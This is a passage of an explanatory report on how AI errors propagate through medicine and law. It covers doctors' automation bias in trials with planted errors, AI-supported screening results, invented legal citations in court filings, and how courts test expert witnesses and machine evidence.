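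Other evidence suggests that expressing uncertainty may reduce trust only slightly, or even increase it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models* cites work by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty. These findings concern AI systems, and people may expect less certainty from a chatbot than from a doctor. None of these studies measured what a human expert loses by saying, "It's probably benign, but about three in ten moles like this turn out to be cancer."

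None of the studies followed confidence through all three links either. Steyvers and colleagues measured how confidence changes between a model and its reader, and Colombatto and colleagues measured how advice changes the recipient's confidence. Adding these effects together would be unreliable, because a doctor may correct some of the model's overconfidence and a patient may discount some of the doctor's.

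A study of the whole chain would record the AI's probability for each case, the doctor's probability before and after seeing it, the words the doctor uses with the patient, the patient's probability and the eventual truth. Researchers could calculate a Brier score at each stage and see where it gets worse. They could also randomly assign some doctors to pass on the probability as a number, then ask patients how competent their doctor seemed. Until someone does this, a clinic with overconfident patients has to guess whether to change the software, the doctors' wording or what it tells patients about both.

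## Evidence from medicine on whether doctors catch AI mistakes

A clinic rarely learns which of the classifier's labels were wrong, so it can hardly measure how many of those errors its dermatologist catches. Researchers therefore show doctors AI advice that has deliberately been made wrong, and count how often the doctors follow it.

### Planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left these recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and put errors into three of the six for the other half.

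Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

The second group's averages include three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, far less often than with good advice. This is only a rough guide to how often the doctors caught the errors, because some of them may never have looked at the wrong recommendations. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how many of these cases the doctors would have got wrong unaided. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation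 or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that the trial had no untrained group. The course may therefore have helped the doctors, even though it did not make them immune to bad advice.

An earlier experiment found lower catch rates. As Sánchez describes it, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

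| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists caught errors at more than twice the rate of the inexperienced ones, but still missed over half. They also disagreed with about 18% of the correct suggestions. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, they would misjudge about 29% of mammograms at these rates, compared with 30% if they copied every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists would misjudge about 38%, so they would have done better to copy. The experiment probably exaggerates both problems, since the ratings had no consequences for patients and some disagreements may have been too small to change a woman's treatment. The simulated product was also wrong far more often than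 systems in clinical use.

For the patient with the mole, the greatest danger is a false all-clear. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median reader found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% on the same cases without AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing warning can mislead a doctor as much as a false one.

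Automation bias may partly be an ordinary willingness to take advice. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine specialists adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human.

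Doctors may not correct themselves even when they learn how their patients fared. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute asked 223 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Khusainov (2026) reports in *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* that an AI system sorted fictional patients into those more and less likely to respond, and that the doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the system's classification when the recoveries contradicted it. In one of the two experiments, they failed to notice that the drug had no effect. A dermatologist who receives biopsy results one at a time could likewise miss a pattern that a tally would reveal.

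### Whether warnings and explanations help

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a way to make doctors more alert to AI mistakes. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

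The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), a study of 272 people, compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. People made better decisions when they were told how the system had done on similar past cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases helped especially when the system was confident and wrong. This suggests that the traffic light mattered more than the benchmark figure in the trial.

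The traffic light might work less well in a hospital. Language models tend to share errors, so the three raters could approve an error that ChatGPT made itself. They are less likely to share an error that a researcher inserted.

An explanation might also help a doctor recognise bad advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither added errors to GPT-4's advice nor corrected the ones it made. The ranges in this table cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations, and the figures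 for the ranked list refer to its first diagnosis.

| Kind of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a ranked list of diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They seem to have done better than the single-diagnosis group because they followed right advice more often and received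 more of it, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason step by step. In cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, the reasoning made no significant difference.

The ranked list did worst, although doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what is missing. That may be true, but GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the ranked list and four with the reasoning, so a few unusually tempting mistakes could account for much of the difference.

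### Mistakes the doctor would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, were able to estimate how much of this agreement came from copying. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen to be difficult. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctors did not see.

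When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, they put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). They still did so in 19 of 47 (40%) when the wrong suggestion was hidden from them. On these figures, the doctors would have made most of the apparently copied mistakes by themselves. The difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

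The assistant helped overall. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The improvement in their first-choice diagnosis was smaller and statistically inconclusive. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant, because the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

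The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of the cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, while accuracy fell by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues counted a case as hard if the unassisted doctors had done badly on it. Cases where those doctors were unlucky would therefore seem to improve with the assistant, and cases where they were lucky would seem to get worse. Still, a loss on easy cases is plausible, because the assistant can't improve an answer that is already right but can lead a doctor away from it.

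### Screening trials

Trials in actual patients have had more favourable results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest, which covers breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

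Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. A safer conclusion is that AI did not make interval cancers much more common.

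The benefit of the extra detection remains somewhat uncertain. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if some would never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme.

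Sánchez cites a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which software marked suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

### Why the two kinds of trial do not conflict

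Wrong AI advice easily misleads radiologists, yet they find more cancers with AI. Both can be true if the advice is usually right. For example, a doctor might be right in 80% of cases on her own, 95% when she sees right advice and only 50% when she sees wrong advice. In a trial where half of the advice is wrong, she would be right 72.5% of the time, and AI would appear to harm her. In a hospital where 5% of the advice is wrong, she would be right almost 93% of the time, although she is just as easily misled. AI would help her as long as it was wrong in less than a third of cases.

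Studies that plant errors in the AI's output measure how often doctors catch its mistakes. Screening trials measure the net result when the AI makes errors at the rate it does in practice, including the effect of mistakes that nobody catches. Doctors who catch few of the AI's mistakes can therefore still get good results if the AI is seldom wrong.

The share of AI mistakes a doctor catches may depend on how often the AI is wrong. Doctors in a trial who see an error in every second case may become suspicious, whereas a radiologist whose software has been right about the last 200 mammograms may hardly look for one. Trials that plant errors could therefore make doctors seem more vigilant than they are at work.

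A woman in a screening programme like the Swedish one has good reason to trust an all-clear at least as much as one from two radiologists without AI, because the trial counted the mistakes that radiologists and AI made together. She has much less reason to believe that the radiologist would have noticed if the AI had missed a cancer in her mammogram. If nobody had measured how well the mole patient's dermatologist and her classifier perform together, he would be relying on her to catch its mistakes, and he would have less reason to trust that. Her check gives him some extra assurance, but probably less than most people would assume.

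### When the AI is the better diagnostician

A doctor's check is most valuable when she knows something the AI does not, or can easily verify what it says. In colonoscopy, for example, she can look at the area the software has marked. Sánchez suggests that open-ended diagnosis is harder to check because checking takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing from scratch. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors six complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those using ordinary references, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difficulty of checking might explain why the doctors gained so little, but the trial did not test the cause. They may also have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or rejected right answers that contradicted their first impressions.

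Newer systems have a larger lead over doctors, at least in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Park (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that it was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 22% without references and 36% with them. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

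The doctors were generalists, but specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. A study at a Boston hospital is meant to help answer that.

Given these figures, it is unclear whether such a doctor should ever overrule the system. If she could correct 36% of its errors on the very hard cases, she would improve on it only if she rejected fewer than about 7% of its right diagnoses. That would be hard for a doctor who could not have reached most of those diagnoses without its help. She may be better at spotting a wrong diagnosis than at finding the right one, but the comparison did not test this, because it compared doctors with the system instead of asking them to review its answers.

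Experience with other systems is discouraging. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human checker lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. One suspected cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. A warning that helps doctors catch wrong advice may therefore also lead them to reject more correct advice.

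The law may give doctors a reason to agree with AI systems. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI system could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors respond by agreeing more often, they will reject fewer of the system's right diagnoses but also correct fewer of its wrong ones. That could help a patient whose doctor is less accurate than the system. But the patient should then give less weight to the doctor's agreement, because the doctor had a legal reason to agree whatever she thought.

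### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI might also erode the skill that doctors need to catch its mistakes. The only direct evidence that Sánchez's search found comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

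The study does not establish that AI caused the fall, though a fall of that size in three months would be alarming if it did. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients who had colonoscopies without it may have differed between the two periods. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. Even if the doctors did become less attentive, the study does not show whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

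When doctors always use AI, losing some of their unaided skill does not necessarily make their patients' usual results worse. The loss matters when the software is unavailable, when a case is of a kind the software handles badly, and when the clinic relies on the doctor to catch the software's errors. Measurements of how often doctors catch errors in a new system may also be out of date after doctors have used it for several years.

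### Replacing individual checks with a measured record

If doctors are unreliable at catching errors one at a time, regulators could instead ask for a record of the AI system's results. Utah is trying a version of this for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a programme in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

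A record of 500 patients can show more than a record of 100. If the system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, the chance of seeing none would be 37% in the first 100 patients but less than 1% in the first 500. If there were no serious mistakes in 500 patients, one could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 could still go unseen for a long time.

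This calculation assumes that the reviewing doctors notice every mistake. If they caught only 60%, they would record three serious mistakes among 500 patients when there were actually five, and the system would look safer than it was. The record would be more trustworthy if some of the reviewers chose a treatment from the patient's information before seeing the AI's choice, and if someone later checked how the patients' skin responded.

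Doctors' everyday experience is a poor substitute for such a record. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen those alerts one patient at a time and had no way to judge the overall pattern.

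Acne is a sensible place to start, since patients can see whether their skin improves and a poorly chosen cream usually does less harm than a missed melanoma. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that it does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI, though a patient who hears that Utah authorised the system might take this as evidence that it works. The agreement relaxes certain rules for 12 months, and people the system physically harms can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive.

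When the 50th patient in the programme gets his prescription, a doctor has approved it, but there is almost no record of how the system performs. By the 5,000th patient, there could be much better evidence about the system, as long as the company publishes the results and has not changed the software since, though probably no doctor will review that patient's prescription. Judging by the trials of planted errors, the later patient may well have the stronger reason to believe that his prescription is right.

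## Evidence from law on invented citations and expert witnesses

When a lawyer makes a mistake in court, someone on the other side is usually paid to find it. Patients have no one in that role. Lawyers now use AI to write arguments for clients and courts, and expert witnesses use it to form opinions for judges and juries. Anyone can look up a case that a lawyer cites, often within minutes, but a damages estimate or a DNA match from a complicated program can take weeks to check, if the other side can check it at all.

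### From a chatbot's answer to a fine

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting cases. ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz put them in a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed in March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

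Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed extracts that ChatGPT had also generated. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

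LoDuca trusted the citations Schwartz gave him, which Schwartz had taken on trust from ChatGPT. Schwartz later testified that he had looked for one of the cases himself, failed to find it and cited it anyway. He had reason to doubt the case, but the court learned of the problem only from the airline's lawyers.

Later mistakes have been harder to see. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. He had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's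 AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

The cases in *Leiske* were real, so someone who only looked up their names would have found nothing wrong. A reader had to read the decisions and compare them with the brief to catch the error. That takes longer and needs some legal skill, though far less than auditing an opaque program.

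The client can have much more at stake than the lawyer. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony. A lawyer could have found that mistake by reading the trial record.

Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing Qatar National Bank in England, did legal research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 authorities they cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court said in June 2025 that it was extraordinary for a lawyer to depend on his client for the accuracy of legal research. Al-Haroun could reasonably have taken the solicitor's use of his research as a sign that it was sound, but the solicitor had checked none of it.

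### What the count of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases. He announced the hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

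The legal data company Vaquill analysed Charlotin's database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the American cases are therefore about laypeople who relied on a chatbot without an expert.

Database entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the 587 entries identify the AI tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries. Where the database gives a dollar figure above $1, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees.

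A fine of that size gives lawyers only a modest reason to check. If looking up every citation in a brief costs $600 of a lawyer's time, a $3,000 fine would justify the effort only when the chance of paying it is above one in five. Most lawyers have stronger reasons, including their reputations, their clients and the risk of suspension. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

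The number of cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

But the database does not measure how often lawyers file invented material. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track the "(necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations". A case gets in only if someone notices the problem, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose that 1,000 filings in one year contain invented cases, that opponents or judges notice 60% of them, and that judges write about half of those. The database could gain 300 entries. If better AI cuts the number of such filings to 700 the next year, but people notice 90% of them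 and judges still write about half of those, the database could gain 315 entries. The count could also fall while the number of such filings grew, if judges got tired of writing about them.

Measuring how often citations are invented requires checking documents that nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimated that researchers cited 146,932 invented works in 2025 alone, and found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of such errors. The figure is a poor guide to courts, because scientific papers have no opposing counsel to challenge their citations. But many briefs are public, so a similar audit of them is possible. Researchers could look up every citation in a random sample of briefs, then read a smaller sample of the cited cases to see whether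 they support the argument.

### Research tools and judges

Lawyers can reduce the risk of invented cases by using a tool that searches a legal database before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test of such tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Many of the failures therefore involved a real case described wrongly, as in *Leiske*. The researchers ran the test in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025, so the results describe old products.

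In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On this evidence, a client might reasonably prefer a tool's first answer to a lawyer's. But the tools still lost about a quarter of the available marks, so their scores don't justify a lawyer skipping the cases. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that using a product from a reputable legal supplier does not remove the risk.

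In July 2025, two judges withdrew faulty orders of their own after lawyers for the parties spotted the mistakes. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey contained quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and an order by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi named people who were not parties to the lawsuit. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in the first case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the second, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

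These two orders are evidence that having an opponent helps expose errors. The losing side had a strong motive to read each order closely and could compare it with published sources. A patient who hears that his mole is benign is pleased with the answer, so he lacks a strong motive to check it, and he has nothing to compare it with.

### How courts test an expert's method

Expert witnesses must meet a legal test that does not apply to doctors and lawyers giving private advice. Satta (2022) explains in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these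 conditions.

Judges decide whether a method is reliable using factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They can ask whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. No factor requires the witness to explain every step. An opaque mole classifier with published error rates could do quite well on these factors, and better than a dermatologist who judges by eye and has never measured her accuracy.

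Some state courts, including New York's, still use the older *Frye* test, under which an expert's method need only be generally accepted in its field. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge considered whether a trustee had harmed a trust by keeping a Bahamas property. The beneficiary's expert estimated what the trust would have earned if the trustee had sold the property and invested the money. He had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his figures. When he testified, he could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. He said that people in his field generally accepted such tools, but could not back this up.

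The court tested Copilot itself by asking it, on three computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The difference of about 0.3% would hardly matter to most damages awards, but a correct calculation from fixed data gives the same answer every time, so the variation showed that Copilot was not doing such a calculation. The judge declined to accept its calculations without evidence that they were reliable. He also said that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance so that the court can hold a hearing on it.

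The court needed no knowledge of language models to check the tool by repeating a question, and almost anyone could do the same. This check can expose a tool that gives inconsistent answers, but it would miss an error if the tool gave the same wrong answer three times.

A New York federal court reached a different result in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a lawsuit over a tool whose head had come off. After writing his report, the plaintiff's expert asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head to its handle. The judge let him testify because his opinion rested on his own experience. That seems right, since he would have given the same opinion without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's agreement with him should not have made the jury more confident, because nobody had shown how often it answered such questions correctly.

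Checking takes much more work when a complicated program produces the central evidence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The defence wanted to examine its source code, which ran to about 170,000 lines. The developer estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The appeals court still ordered access, under conditions to protect trade secrets. People wrote TrueAllele's code line by line, but reading the code of a neural network would reveal much less about why it gave a particular answer, so an opponent would do better to ask to test it on cases where the answer is known.

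### An expert with the right credentials

Satta worries about experts who give opinions outside their own field, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. His main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard in 1988. The state charged him with attempted murder, so it had to show the spit could have killed the guard. HIV does not spread through saliva. Two of the prosecution's three experts said it could, but one was a psychologist and the other an orthopaedic surgeon. The defence called a virologist who ran a research programme on HIV.

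The jury convicted Weeks, and three higher courts upheld the verdict. Satta still thinks that judges, lawyers and jurors can often spot a witness trespassing outside her field, because they need only ask whether she is an expert on the subject, not whether she is right. Trials routinely bring out a witness's degrees, publications and experience, and a layperson can tell orthopaedic surgery from virology. Satta admits that subtler cases are harder. He adds that calling a trespasser is evidence against the side that does it, since lawyers would normally prefer a real specialist if they could find one who agreed with them.

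Trusting a qualified expert fails when the expert passes on an AI tool's mistakes. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending a law against election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI). Its expert, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, submitted a sworn declaration that cited two nonexistent papers and gave the wrong authors for a third. After the other side's lawyers noticed the problem, Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not noticed that it added the references. Judge Laura Provinzino did not doubt his qualifications, but she excluded the declaration and refused to let him file a corrected one. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

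Hancock's credentials were highly relevant, and nobody could have predicted this from them. Readers had believed his references because they trusted him to be careful. Once they learned that he had not checked some of the references, they had less reason to trust his care in the rest of the declaration, even though most of it may have been sound.

A few months later, in a copyright case that music publishers had brought against Anthropic, one of the company's data scientists cited a real article in her declaration, but with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers said that Claude had introduced the errors when they used it to format the citation. Titles and authors are about the easiest facts to verify, but the lawyers said their manual check had missed the errors. The judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the article.

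Satta's idea can be extended by separating an expert's opinion from her assurance that a tool works. The witness in *Weber* may have known a great deal about trusts, but he was speaking outside that field when he vouched for Copilot, and a few simple questions exposed this. The dermatologist could likewise testify about moles, but she could vouch for the classifier's accuracy only if she knew how its testers had measured it. Lawyers can find out whether she knows by asking what she entered, whether she could repeat the result and what the tests covered.

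A strict ban on trespassing would exclude too much. Doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, and Rule 703 lets experts use the kinds of information that others in their field reasonably rely on. In criminal cases, American law is less tolerant of experts who merely pass on someone else's result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) discusses *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an expert may not present an absent analyst's drug-test findings to the jury as the basis for her own opinion if the analyst made them for use as evidence. The defendant has a right to confront the analyst but can't confront a classifier in the same way, so he depends even more on the expert's ability to explain why anyone should believe it.

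### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee responsible for the evidence rules, writes in his report that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach her conclusion. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

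The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* gives the version published in August 2025, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. After mixed public comments, the committee drafted a stricter version limited to AI. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to notify the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability.

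Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this if an expert shows how the system was trained and validation studies establish a low error rate. This is close to Ortmann's view that people can answer for a test when they cannot explain the mechanism. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the testing conditions resembled the case, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether the training data represent the relevant population. The last question matters most to the dark-skinned patient in the earlier example.

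The rule is a long way from taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing the new draft for comment. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

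Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. He wants to extend it to statements by AI, with exceptions for those that deserve admission. Furman's committee thought the present rule was unlikely to apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal has the advantage of treating a witness who repeats a chatbot's answer as someone passing on a claim he did not work out himself. But courts would still need some way to decide which AI statements to admit, and error rates would probably be more useful for this than rules designed for people.

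New South Wales has been stricter with experts. A practice note from its Supreme Court, in force from February 2025, barred experts from using generative AI to prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. Those who get permission must identify the AI-assisted parts and the program, and keep a record of how they used it, including their prompts. An expert who followed these rules would have a record of what he typed, which the witness in *Weber* had forgotten. But a careful expert needs permission even for harmless uses, and the rule depends on experts admitting that they used AI.

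### What an opponent's silence is worth

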